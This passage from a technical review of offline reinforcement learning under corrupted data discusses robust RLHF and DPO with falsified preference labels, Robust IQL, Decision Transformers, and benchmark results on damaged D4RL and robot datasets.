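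If the data cover a good policy but not everything else, value iteration with a penalty for each state and action no longer works well in this analysis. Since the relevant features are unknown, each penalty has to allow for the least favourable set of up to 2s features. This set differs between states, so the penalties add up to far more than the actual uncertainty.

Tran and colleagues avoid this with an actor-critic method, which alternates between two steps. The critic estimates the current policy's value from the starting state, choosing the lowest value consistent with the data. The actor then adjusts the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. Because the policy is fixed before it is evaluated, only its value from the starting state has to be a cautious estimate, and the values of individual states and actions can be too high.

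The loss from false records grows with √(sε) instead of √(dε), where s is the number of relevant features, d is the total number of features and ε is the share of false runs. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000 and 1 per cent of runs false, √(sε) is about 0.3 and √(dε) is 10. Both are also multiplied by factors that depend on coverage and the task length H, including H³, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks unless errors are very rare. The sampling error falls only as the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving it takes 16 times as many runs.

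The method is also hard to run, because the version with √ε searches over sets of features, which is impractical in large problems. A faster estimator gives a weaker guarantee, which scales with ε^(1/4) instead of √ε (about 0.32 instead of 0.1 when ε is 1 per cent). Even then, the critic's step has no known efficient algorithm. The result shows that the records can contain enough information to learn a good policy, but does not give a practical way to extract it.

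### Wrong human preferences

Some rewards come from people who compare two results and say which is better. Developers of language models use such comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward function to the comparisons and then trains a policy to maximise it. Under the usual model of preferences, people prefer an answer whose reward is 2 points higher about 88 per cent of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward function.

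Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an adversary change a share ε of the comparisons, including the behaviour that people compared. Their method repeats two steps:

1. Keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons that the current reward function explains best.
2. Fit the reward function again to those comparisons.

When the fit stops improving, a robust offline method trains the policy on the estimated rewards. If the data cover every direction in the features, the loss is nearly proportional to ε. Under two weaker conditions on coverage, the loss grows with √ε or ε^(1/4). The developer must again supply ε, and trimming can discard honest but unusual preferences along with false ones. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends this approach to several agents,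 and one of its lemmas requires the measure of coverage to be at least five times ε.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, consider only false labels and reduce both RLHF and DPO to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers. They judged the guarantees in a 2024 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper to be either weaker than necessary or incompletely proved; the results above come from the July 2026 version. For DPO under a milder model of corruption, Zhou and colleagues' bound falls as 1/√n with n comparisons, whereas an earlier bound fell as 1/n^(1/4).

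The proofs also show that the order of errors matters. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer answer A, and each person reverses their reply with a probability of 25 per cent to protect their privacy. A then gets 65 per cent of the replies, and the developer, who knows the reversal rate, can recover the true 80 per cent. If someone falsifies 1 per cent of the replies after the reversals and shifts A's share by 1 point, the correction doubles that error to 2 points. If the falsification comes first, the reversals halve the 1-point error and the correction restores it to 1 point.

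*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) proposes defending DPO against deliberately reversed labels by removing the K comparisons that most affect training, or giving them less weight. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) combines protection against false labels with measures against policies that exploit errors in the estimated reward and against needlessly long answers.

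### How well the worst case describes accidents

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides robust methods for preferences into those that assume a particular kind of noise, which may be unrealistic, and those that prepare for the worst case, which tend to be too cautious. Random errors can do much less damage than the worst case. If 1 per cent of survival outcomes are reversed at random, a true survival rate of 80 per cent appears to be 79.4 per cent. When the error rate is the same for every treatment, their order does not change. Similarly, if 10 per cent of preference labels are reversed at random, a reward difference of 2 appears to be about 1.4, but the better answer still has the higher estimated reward.

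Accidents can also concentrate errors as the adversary does in the proof. A software fault that miscodes one rarely used drug can falsify every record of that drug while leaving the overall error rate far below 1 per cent. The error rate within each combination of state and action therefore matters more than the average for the dataset.

Systematic errors may not fit the ε-contamination model. An oximeter that reads slightly high makes almost every record slightly wrong, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Ye and colleagues' measure suits this case better, because small errors add little to ζ. Neither measure captures a doctor's unrecorded reason for giving more of a drug, because every entry is still correct and ε is zero.

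Ye and colleagues' experiments also show that random errors can sometimes do serious damage. With random reward errors, two standard methods, EDAC and SAC-N, scored above 7,000 on a simulated running robot but slightly below zero on a walking one. With random errors in the next state, both methods scored below zero on the running robot too.

At the other extreme, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) prove in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can do well even if every reward is wrong, provided that a sufficiently pessimistic method learns it from data with a favourable bias. Pessimism makes the policy stay in situations that the data cover. If every policy that stays there is nearly as good as the best policy, the reward labels hardly affect how well the learned policy performs.

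One example is a grid where the aim is to reach a key without touching lava. Recording stops early if a run touches lava, but a run that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The pessimistic method assigns the lowest value to what follows a short recording, so it prefers the long runs that reach the key. It solved the task even when the rewards were all zero, random or the reverse of the true ones. Behaviour cloning failed on the same data.

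This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which covers even the least helpful data possible. The theorem also requires the states and actions to be correct. Hospital records may not have the favourable bias, since a short stay in intensive care can mean either a quick recovery or an early death. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias conflicts with the user's aim, even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour. They also point out that broader data can make a policy more sensitive to wrong rewards, because more kinds of behaviour, including bad ones, count as well supported.

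## Experiments with damaged benchmark data: methods that estimate values

### The standard design

The worst-case proofs give little idea of how much harm ordinary errors do, so researchers damage good data on purpose and train policies on it. Most use D4RL, a public collection of records from simulated tasks, particularly the records from three running robots called HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. A run with Walker2d or Hopper ends early if the robot falls, while HalfCheetah's runs always last 1,000 steps.

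Later studies copied the design of Yang and colleagues, which has four steps:

1. Take a clean dataset. The main tests use "medium-replay" data, which another policy produced while it was still learning to run, so clumsy and competent attempts are mixed together.
2. Choose 30 per cent of the records at random and falsify one part of each: the state, the action, the reward or the next state.
3. Train a policy on the damaged data.
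4. Run the policy in the undamaged simulator and score it on a scale where 0 is a policy that acts at random and 100 is an expert.

Random damage shifts every number in a state or action by up to one standard deviation in either direction. For rewards, Yang and colleagues substituted random numbers between −30 and 30, because offline methods tended to tolerate smaller errors. For adversarial damage, they trained value functions on the clean data, then searched within the same one-standard-deviation limit for the false state, action or next state with the lowest estimated value. Adversarial damage to rewards reverses their sign.

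*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) applies this design to policies that first train on recorded data and then keep learning by trial and error. The damage can affect either the recorded data or the new experience.

### Which methods fail

The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for random damage, averaged over the three robots. EDAC is a pessimistic method that trains many Q-functions and lowers the value of actions on which they disagree. Robust IQL is Yang and colleagues' own improvement on implicit Q-learning (IQL).

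| Falsified part | Behaviour cloning | EDAC | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 18.6 | 57.6 |
| Average | 23.7 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 60.0 |
| Fall from clean score | 0.4% | 68.5% | 31.2% | 17.0% |

EDAC's score fell by 68.5 per cent, which implies a clean score of about 75, well above IQL's 63. The method that does best on clean data can therefore be among the worst on damaged data. MSG, another pessimistic method with many Q-functions, fell by 61.5 per cent. Both methods were already very sensitive when only 10 per cent of the states, rewards or next states were false.

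EDAC performed better on data with false actions than any other method tested, including Robust IQL. This is probably because a false action leaves the reward and the next state correct, so the estimated values stay in a sensible range. Describing a method as robust to corruption is therefore not very informative without specifying the kind of corruption.

Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4 per cent, partly because it uses neither rewards nor next states, so half of the tests could not affect it. False states lowered its score by about 10 per cent, while false actions raised it by about 8 per cent, probably by chance. Its score on clean data was also only about 24, which left little room for it to fall. Adversarial false actions halved its score.

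IQL held up against three of the four kinds of damage, but with false next states it did worse than cloning.

### Why copying protects IQL

IQL trains three functions, each with its own loss. The first loss fits the value of each recorded action:

$$L_Q=\left(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

This resembles the Q-learning update but uses V(s′), a learned value for the next state, instead of the maximum over all possible actions there. IQL therefore never has to estimate the value of an action that is missing from the records.

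The second loss fits V:

$$L_V=\left|\tau-\mathbf{1}(x<0)\right|x^2,\qquad x=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The term **1**(x<0) is 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues set τ to 0.7, so an error is weighted by 0.7 when the recorded action is better than V and by 0.3 when it is worse. If a state has two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, V settles at 7 instead of the average, 5. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action.

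The third loss trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, each with the weight

$$\exp\left(\beta\left[Q(s,a)-V(s)\right]\right)$$

With β at 3, as in these experiments, an action worth 0.5 more than V gets a weight of 4.5 and one worth 0.5 less gets a weight of 0.22, so the policy copies the better action about 20 times as strongly.

A wrong value can therefore change how strongly the policy copies an action, but the policy still copies recorded actions. EDAC instead adjusts its policy towards the action with the highest estimated value, so an error can lead it to actions that nobody took. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on Hopper and Walker2d with 10 per cent of each part of the data falsified. When they kept IQL's value estimates but trained the policy to maximise Q instead of copying actions, its score fell almost to zero, below that of cloning. Removing the asymmetric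 second loss lowered the score less.

The protection is limited because the weights grow exponentially with the estimates. If an estimate is too high by 2, the weight on that action is about 400 times too large.

### A bound on the damage to IQL

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much total reward IQL loses when it trains on damaged data instead of clean data:

$$V_{\text{clean}}-V_{\text{damaged}}\le\frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}\right)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

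Here R_max is the largest possible reward, N is the number of records, and M measures how poor the coverage is. IQL's errors in copying its weighted targets are e₁ on the clean data and e₂ on the damaged data. Both usually shrink as N grows.

The total corruption, ζ, counts false rewards and next states much as Ye and colleagues' measure does. False states and actions count only through a logarithm, so distorting an action's apparent frequency tenfold adds 2.3, and distorting it a hundredfold adds 4.6. The second term shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows if ζ grows more slowly than N. If a fixed share of the records is badly wrong, the term remains and grows with the square root of that share, as in Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for data with gaps.

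The bound is too loose to predict the scores in the table. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. But 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000, so the second term exceeds 100 unless Mζ/N is below 0.000025.

The proof also assumes that IQL has learned the correct V despite the damage. False next states can easily violate this assumption.

### Why false next states do the most harm

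IQL fits Q to the target r + γV(s′). Adding random noise to every joint at once can produce a posture the robot never adopts. V has to extrapolate there, so its estimate may be far too high or too low. Yang and colleagues found that false next states made the targets heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution. False rewards hardly changed the shape of the distribution.

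Extreme targets are a problem because the first loss squares the errors. Suppose nine targets for a good action are 50 and a false next state makes the tenth −450. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of the targets, so one bad record lowers the action's estimated value from 50 to 0.

### The three repairs in Robust IQL

The simplest repair is normalisation, which Robust IQL applies to the states and next states before training. It subtracts the mean from each measurement and divides by the standard deviation, so that measurements with large values don't dominate. Yang and colleagues found that this helped against all four kinds of damage, although earlier work had found little benefit on clean data.

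The second repair replaces the squared error with the Huber loss:

$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x|\le\delta\\ |x|-\delta/2 & \text{if } |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

Beyond the threshold δ, the loss grows linearly, so a target 500 away affects the estimate no more than one 5 away. With δ at 1, the estimate in the example above is 49.9 instead of 0. But if six of the ten targets were −450, the estimate would be about −449. The Huber loss therefore protects against a minority of bad records for an action, but not when most of the records for a rare action are false.

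Yang and colleagues prove that the Huber estimate approaches the right answer as records accumulate, even when the errors are so extreme that their variance is infinite. The proof requires the errors to average zero for each state and action, so it doesn't cover a sensor that always reads high.

The third repair changes how IQL combines its Q-functions. IQL trains two and uses the lower estimate. The two tend to disagree more on false records, so using the lower estimate reduces the value assigned to those records, and the policy copies them less. This helps against most kinds of damage but makes things worse when next states are false, because the minimum repeatedly selects extremely low estimates and repeated updates drive the values towards minus infinity. Robust IQL instead trains three or five Q-functions and uses a low quantile of their estimates. If five Q-functions give −40, 48, 50,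 51 and 53, the minimum is −40, while the 25 per cent quantile is the second-lowest estimate, 48.

This version of pessimism penalises records in the data, whereas ordinary pessimism penalises actions that are missing from it. If the Q-functions disagree about a correct but unusual record, the method penalises it just as it would a false one.

### How much the repairs gain

With false next states, the average score rose from 18.6 to 57.6. Over all four kinds of random damage it rose from 43.6 to 60.0, and over all four adversarial kinds from 33.1 to 56.2. Uncertainty weighting raised MSG's average under random damage from 17.0 to 34.0, which is still below plain IQL. When Yang and colleagues removed the repairs one at a time, with 20 per cent of each part false, removing the Huber loss lowered the score the most.

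Robust IQL also outperformed IQL on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and rewards are sparse. With 20 per cent of the records false, Robust IQL averaged 34.5 and IQL 19.4, while behaviour cloning and EDAC scored zero in every test. Robust IQL needs little extra computation, taking 9.2 seconds for 1,000 training steps on Hopper, compared with 8.7 for IQL.

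Robust IQL still performs worst when the states are false. Yang and colleagues attribute this to an additional distribution shift, since the policy is trained on false states and then tested on true ones. When they doubled the size of the adversarial changes to actions, Robust IQL's score on Walker2d fell from 66.1 to 7.9.

The results also depend on tuning. Yang and colleagues considered 24 combinations of settings and used different ones for different robots and kinds of damage. For the Hopper robot, for example, they set the quantile to 50 per cent with false next states and 25 per cent with false states. A hospital wouldn't know which kind of damage its records contain, so it wouldn't know which settings to use.

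### Good scores from useless rewards

A good score on data with false rewards may not show that a method handles them well, because the method could score just as well by ignoring the rewards. Li and colleagues, whose theorem on wrong rewards appears in the previous section, tested this with about 16,000 trained policies. The wrong rewards were all zero, random or reversed, as in the grid with the key and the lava. On several datasets, policies trained on these rewards still performed better than the behaviour policy and its clone. A few also performed better than policies trained on the true rewards.

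The mechanism in Hopper is the same as in the grid. Recording stops when the robot falls, and for the tests with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also deleted the last record before the stop. The data therefore contain almost nothing about what happens after a fall, so a pessimistic policy learns to stay upright whatever the reward labels are. In one of the Hopper datasets, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that stays upright also scores well.

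In HalfCheetah, by contrast, all runs have the same length, so a run's length does not indicate its quality. Policies trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or its clone. In a HalfCheetah dataset that mixes expert and mediocre runs, scores fell as the rewards differed more from the true ones.

The results also depend on the method. ATAC and PSPI, the two methods proven to be pessimistic, benefited most from the favourable data. CQL, a popular method that lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, failed almost completely on Walker2d with wrong rewards.

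Li and colleagues therefore recommend training every method on wrong rewards as a control. They turn the result into a measure of how much the data help:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^*-J_{\text{worst}},\,0\right)}$$

Here J* is the best achievable score and J_worst is the lowest score obtained with zero, random or negated rewards. If J* is 100 and J_worst is 80, the measure is 5. If J_worst is 20, the measure is 1.25. In the second case, a good score with the true rewards is much better evidence that the method uses those rewards.

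This complicates but doesn't overturn the reward results of Yang and colleagues. They used medium-replay data, where Li and colleagues found a smaller bias and generally lower scores with wrong rewards. Robust IQL also beat cloning with false rewards on HalfCheetah, where all runs are the same length, by 43.6 to 35.8. Training with constant rewards would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from the 70 per cent of rewards that were correct.

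The damage also preserved the order of the actions' average rewards. Suppose an action's true reward is r. Reversing the sign in a random 30 per cent of its records leaves an average of 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r, and every action's average shrinks by the same factor. Substituting random numbers centred on zero leaves 0.7r, with more noise. EDAC did better with the "adversarial" reversals (39.6) than with the random rewards (15.2). These tests therefore measure tolerance of noise, not tolerance of rewards that consistently favour the wrong action. In Li and colleagues' experiments, standard methods overcame such rewards only when the data happened to help.

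The same mechanism can be useful for safety. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe record from a set of safety benchmarks and ran ATAC and PSPI without any safety rule. The policies were about as good as those of the best specialised methods on most tasks, though they call these results preliminary. But the mechanism also preserves any prejudice in the data. If doctors seldom gave a treatment to a group of patients, a pessimistic policy will tend to withhold it from them too, and correcting the rewards may not change that.

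### Sharpness-aware training

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, keep the losses and change how training minimises them, whereas the repairs in Robust IQL change the losses themselves. They suspect that false records create sharp minima, which are settings of the network's weights where the loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. Suppose one setting has a loss of 1.0 that rises to 3.0 nearby, and another has a loss of 1.2 that rises only to 1.4. Sharpness-aware training favours the second setting, although ordinary training would favour the first because its loss is lower.

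In each update, the algorithm first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It then calculates the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. Xu and Chen apply this only to V, because applying it to the policy or to Q alone lowered scores in a test on HalfCheetah.

The experiments tested false states and a mixture of false states, actions and rewards, with 30 per cent of the data damaged. The mixture did not include false next states, the kind of damage that reduced IQL's performance most.

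| Damage | IQL | IQL, sharpness-aware | Robust IQL | Robust IQL, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

The improvement that Xu and Chen describe as consistent appeared in all 12 comparisons for IQL, but Robust IQL got worse in four of its 12, including a drop from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper. About half of IQL's gain under adversarial damage comes from a single comparison, in which the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 and varied widely between runs. Each figure is an average of three runs. The best ρ depended on the robot and on whether the damage was random or adversarial.

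More surprisingly, plain IQL did as well as Robust IQL under random damage. When only the states were false, Robust IQL led on all three robots in Yang and colleagues' tests, but in Xu and Chen's tests it led on two and trailed by 14 points on Hopper. Xu and Chen built on Yang and colleagues' published code, so the discrepancy probably reflects chance and small differences in set-up. This suggests that a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better.

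### Random actions in the data

Some newer experiments reduce the quality of the recorded behaviour instead of falsifying records. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) replaced 20 to 40 per cent of the actions with random ones during data collection. If the robot carried out those actions, their recorded results are correct. The policy then has to avoid copying bad decisions, which is easier than detecting false entries.

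Drift Q-Learning makes the policy propose several actions for each state, 32 by default. Training moves each proposal towards the recorded action and away from the other proposals, so that they don't all become the same. Suppose a proposal is 0.2, the recorded action is 0.6 and the weighted average of the other proposals is 0.3. The attraction is +0.4 and the repulsion is −0.1, so the training target is 0.5. A second term in the loss pushes the proposals towards actions with higher estimated values. When the recorded action is random, this term has to outweigh the attraction.

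Houssaini and colleagues tested Drift Q-Learning on two tasks from the benchmark OGBench. It had the highest success rate at every level of damage when a robot arm had to move a cube. In a large maze, the older method ReBRAC was better at the milder levels, and Drift Q-Learning led only when 40 per cent of the actions were random. Drift Q-Learning still adjusts its actions by following the value function, so it may share EDAC's weakness to false next states, which these tests don't cover.

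Gao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Data*, reports a similar result with a different remedy, which limits how fast the Q-function can change between similar inputs and so keeps its estimates from rising steeply outside the data. With this limit, two existing methods reached expert-level performance on data that was again correctly recorded, even though 70 per cent of it came from random policies.

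### What independent noise leaves out

In a real log, the next state of one record is the state of the following record, so one wrong reading appears in both. Yang and colleagues falsify states and next states separately and note that their work doesn't cover errors shared between records. The difference also affects the error rate. If 30 per cent of readings were wrong independently of each other, 51 per cent of records would contain at least one wrong reading, because each record contains two. A shared error is also harder to detect, because the two records agree.

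The noise in these tests has no consistent direction and is spread evenly across common and rare situations, unlike the oximeter errors and missing boluses in hospital data. Averaging, the Huber loss and disagreement between Q-functions all work best when correct records of the same situation outnumber incorrect ones. If a fault affects every record of one drug, the Q-functions may all give nearly the same wrong value.

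Noise of one standard deviation on every joint also tends to produce states that look wrong, which makes it easier to spot than a dose entered for the wrong hour, which looks like any other dose.

Finally, the simulator gives the trained policy perfect readings, but a policy used in a hospital would often get its readings from the same faulty devices that supplied its training data.

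## Experiments with small, damaged datasets: sequence models, data repair and data selection

Yang and colleagues kept their datasets at full size, so their results don't show what happens when records are both few and partly false. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested both faults together in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*. They kept a random 10 per cent of the runs by the three running robots and 1 per cent of the runs in Adroit, a group of tasks for a simulated robot hand. This left 20 runs for HalfCheetah and 50 for each hand task. They also used three datasets from a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, which they kept at full size because the smallest has only 19 runs. The other two have 613 each.

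They then falsified 30 per cent of the states, actions or rewards, using errors the same size as those in Yang and colleagues' tests. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they treated each run as a continuous log, so each false reading affected two neighbouring records.

### The Decision Transformer

The method that coped best without any special protection was the Decision Transformer, which doesn't estimate a value function. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it predicts the next action from the recent history. For each step, the history includes the state, the action and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the run:

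$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

If the last three rewards in a run are 2, 5 and 3, the returns-to-go at those steps are 10, 8 and 3. During training, the network learns to predict the recorded action from the current state, the return-to-go and a history of up to 20 steps. It thus learns which actions tend to go with high or low returns-to-go. When the policy runs, the developer sets a high return-to-go, and the network produces the kind of action that went with such values in the data.

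Errors spread less than in temporal-difference learning. If the log gives the last reward as 30 instead of 3, the returns-to-go become 37, 35 and 30, but the error stays within that run. In Q-learning, it could also change the estimates for other runs that pass through the same state. A false state is one wrong input among as many as 20, and it never enters the target for another estimate. Random reward errors also tend to cancel when summed. In a run of 1,000 steps, 300 random rewards between −30 and 30 typically add up to an error of about 300, compared with 9,000 if they were all at the same extreme.

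### The Robust Decision Transformer

Xu and colleagues' own method adds three protections to the Decision Transformer and also trains the network to predict rewards.

Embedding dropout deals with false inputs. The network converts each state, action and return-to-go into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, the method sets a random 10 or 20 per cent of these numbers to zero, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropping whole states worked less well, because a damaged run has less spare information to replace them.

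Gaussian weighting deals with false labels, which here are the actions and rewards that the network has to predict. Each label gets the weight

$$w=e^{-\beta\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference between the prediction and the recorded value, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. With β at 1, a label that the network misses by 0.5 keeps 78 per cent of its weight, and one that it misses by 2 keeps 2 per cent. The Huber loss in Robust IQL only caps the influence of an extreme record, whereas this weight reduces it almost to zero.

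Iterative correction changes the data, starting halfway through training. It finds labels whose prediction error is far above average and permanently replaces them with the network's own predictions. If it changes any rewards, it also recalculates the returns-to-go. In a test with false actions, 80 to 90 per cent of the labels it selected at that stage were false. The method would have overwritten the rest even though they were correct.

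Of the three, Gaussian weighting helped the most on its own, but all three together worked best. Xu and colleagues corrected actions only in the tests with false actions, and rewards only in the tests with false rewards. This choice required knowing which part of the data was false, as did the tuning of Robust IQL. They left false states uncorrected because training the network to predict states lowered its scores on the kitchen and hand tasks. A kitchen state has 60 dimensions, compared with nine for an action.

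### How the methods scored

The table gives average scores under random damage to states, actions or rewards. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), mentioned earlier, lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions. The overall average covers the three task groups to its left.

| Method | Running robots, 10% of runs | Kitchen | Robot hand, 1% of runs | Average | Running robots, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
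| Behaviour cloning | 9.1 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 31.1 | 26.6 |
| CQL | 7.9 | 3.6 | −0.1 | 3.8 | 31.0 |
| Robust IQL | 13.7 | 35.4 | 38.9 | 29.3 | 47.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 21.2 | 33.6 | 80.6 | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 28.0 | 47.3 | 98.2 | 57.8 | 53.3 |

The methods ranked similarly under adversarial damage, with averages of 54.3 for the Robust Decision Transformer, 41.7 for the plain Decision Transformer and 30.1 for Robust IQL.

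The sequence models' lead is much smaller when all the runs are included. Robust IQL scored slightly higher than the Robust Decision Transformer when the actions or rewards were false. Robust IQL's average is lower because it scored 22.7 with false states, compared with 39.4 in Yang and colleagues' tests, where the next states stayed correct. Xu and colleagues also suspect that Robust IQL needed more training than they gave it on the full datasets.

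Some of the transformers' advantage may come from the type of network. When Xu and colleagues replaced Robust IQL's policy network with a transformer, its scores rose, especially on the hand tasks, but didn't exceed those of the Robust Decision Transformer. The same change did not help MSG with uncertainty weighting, possibly because its value estimates were already too poor.

In another test, Xu and colleagues trained policies on damaged data and then disturbed the readings during use, as a faulty instrument might. On the kitchen and hand tasks, the Robust Decision Transformer stayed stable even under the largest disturbances, while the plain version and Robust IQL got much worse. Xu and colleagues left improvements on the running robots for later work.

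### Separating scarcity from error

All these scores come from damaged data, so they combine the losses from scarcity and from error. Behaviour cloning offers a way to separate the two. It ignores rewards, so its score with false rewards is in effect its score on clean data. For the running robots, cutting the data to a tenth of the runs lowered that score from 28.7 to 10.6, a far larger loss than the further 2 to 3 points that false states or actions took away.

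On the small datasets for the other tasks, false states and actions lowered scores more than they did for the running robots. Cloning scored 36.3 in the kitchen and 69.7 on the hand tasks with correct states and actions, and 12 to 21 points lower with false ones. Part of the reason may be that the running robots' scores were already so low that they could not fall much further.

For the other methods, the table shows only the combined effect of having fewer runs when 30 per cent of one element is false. Removing 90 per cent of the runs lowered every method's score on the running robots, from a 47 per cent drop for the Robust Decision Transformer to a 75 per cent drop for CQL.

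### Expert data and imitation

Cloning has a higher overall average than Robust IQL only because of the hand tasks, where the data come from an expert. Robust IQL scored higher than cloning on the running-robot and kitchen tasks, and slightly higher than the plain Decision Transformer on the kitchen tasks. An average over a different mix of tasks could therefore rank these methods differently.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of data quality more directly by using two versions of the running-robot data, one from a mediocre policy and one from an expert. They kept 2 per cent of each, or about 20,000 steps per robot. On the mediocre data, Robust IQL and the Decision Transformer scored about the same, with 35.1 and 34.8. On the expert data, the Decision Transformer scored 32.3 and Robust IQL 27.6. Expert data seem to favour imitation, but the Robust Decision Transformer scored highest on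 both the mediocre and expert data, with 42.0 and 44.1.

Expert data did not always produce a better policy either. On HalfCheetah, the Robust Decision Transformer scored an average of about 31 after training on mediocre runs and only 9 after training on expert runs, although expert runs produced the better policy on Walker2d. A few expert runs may be too similar for a policy to learn from them how to recover from mistakes, as were the laps in Ross and colleagues' racing game.

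### When a surprising record is true

Gaussian weighting treats a large prediction error as a sign that a label is false, so it can also suppress correct labels that are hard to predict because the dataset contains few like them. Suppose 1,000 patients received the standard dose of a drug, and ten with a rare condition correctly received three times as much. Early in training, the network predicts the standard dose for everyone. If its error is 0.1 on each ordinary record and 2 on each unusual one, then with β = 1 their weights are 0.99 and 0.018, respectively. The ten unusual records together have less than a fifth of the weight of one ordinary record. The network therefore learns little from them, so its error on them stays large and their weights stay low.

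Without the weighting, the network would be more likely to learn the exception, provided that the state includes the rare condition. If the state omits it, the unusual doses look like random errors, and no weighting scheme can separate the two using those records alone.

The opposite mistake can also happen. If a software fault triples every recorded dose on one ward, the network soon learns to predict the tripled dose there, so the error becomes small and the false records keep their full weight. The weight therefore measures how predictable a record is. In Xu and colleagues' tests, predictability was a reasonable substitute for correctness because 70 per cent of the labels were correct and the false ones had no consistent pattern.

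β determines how readily the method discounts unusual records, and the tests give little guidance on how to choose it. For actions, Xu and colleagues set β to 1 for the running robots, 30 for the kitchen tasks and either 0.1 or 10 for the hand tasks, depending on which part of the data was false. A label that differs from the network's prediction by 0.3 keeps 7 per cent of its weight when β is 30 and 99 per cent when it is 0.1.

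*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) presents a different weighting method, TRACER. It uses Bayesian inference to estimate a distribution of possible values for an action instead of a single number. It then calculates the entropy of that distribution, which is higher when the values are more spread out, and uses it to reduce the influence of records that look corrupted. The paper reports better results than several earlier methods on individual and combined types of damage. But the value of a rare treatment is uncertain even when all its records are correct, so TRACER may give those records too little weight. Ye and colleagues' uncertainty weighting has the same weakness.

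### Choosing which demonstrations to trust

Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, try to protect rare but important records when they select data. In their example of a robot arm picking up an object, most records show the arm moving through the air and few show the grasp, even though the task fails without it.

The filter uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a record with the density around its nearest neighbours. Suppose 300 of 10,000 records show a grasp. They differ from the rest, but each has other grasps close by, so the density around it is similar to that around its neighbours and it gets a normal score. A false reading far from all the other records gets a high score. This only works if there are enough similar records. If the calculation uses 20 neighbours and the data contain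 only five grasps, most of a grasp's neighbours are ordinary movements, and the grasp looks false.

The full method has four steps:

1. Train one network to compress and reconstruct the states and another to do the same for the actions, so that the compressed versions capture the main patterns.
2. Calculate the outlier score of each compressed state and action. Trust the half of the states and the half of the actions with the lowest scores.
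3. Train diffusion models on the pairs in which both the state and the action are trusted.
4. If only one of the two is trusted, use it to help restore the other. Discard the pair if neither is.

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that training adds to clean data in many small steps. Reversing these steps turns a noisy entry into a plausible clean one. A second network estimates how much noise each distrusted entry contains, so the method can leave entries with little noise unchanged.

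Chen and colleagues tested data repair on simulated robots, adding noise to 20 per cent of the states and 20 per cent of the actions in most tasks. After the repair, the cloned policy's success rate rose from 44 to 91 per cent at picking up an object and from 68 to 80 per cent at pushing one. It rose only from 46 to 52 per cent when a robot hand had to rotate a block, with 40 per cent of the states and actions damaged.

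They also compared the repair with a cloning method that gives suspicious records less weight. With five policies each, on the picking task weighting reached 53 per cent and repair reached 92 per cent. On the block task, both reached about 55 per cent.

The success rate on the picking task depended heavily on how much of the data the filter trusted:

| Share trusted | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
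|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 54% | 71% | 85% | 88% | 91% | 33% | 3% |

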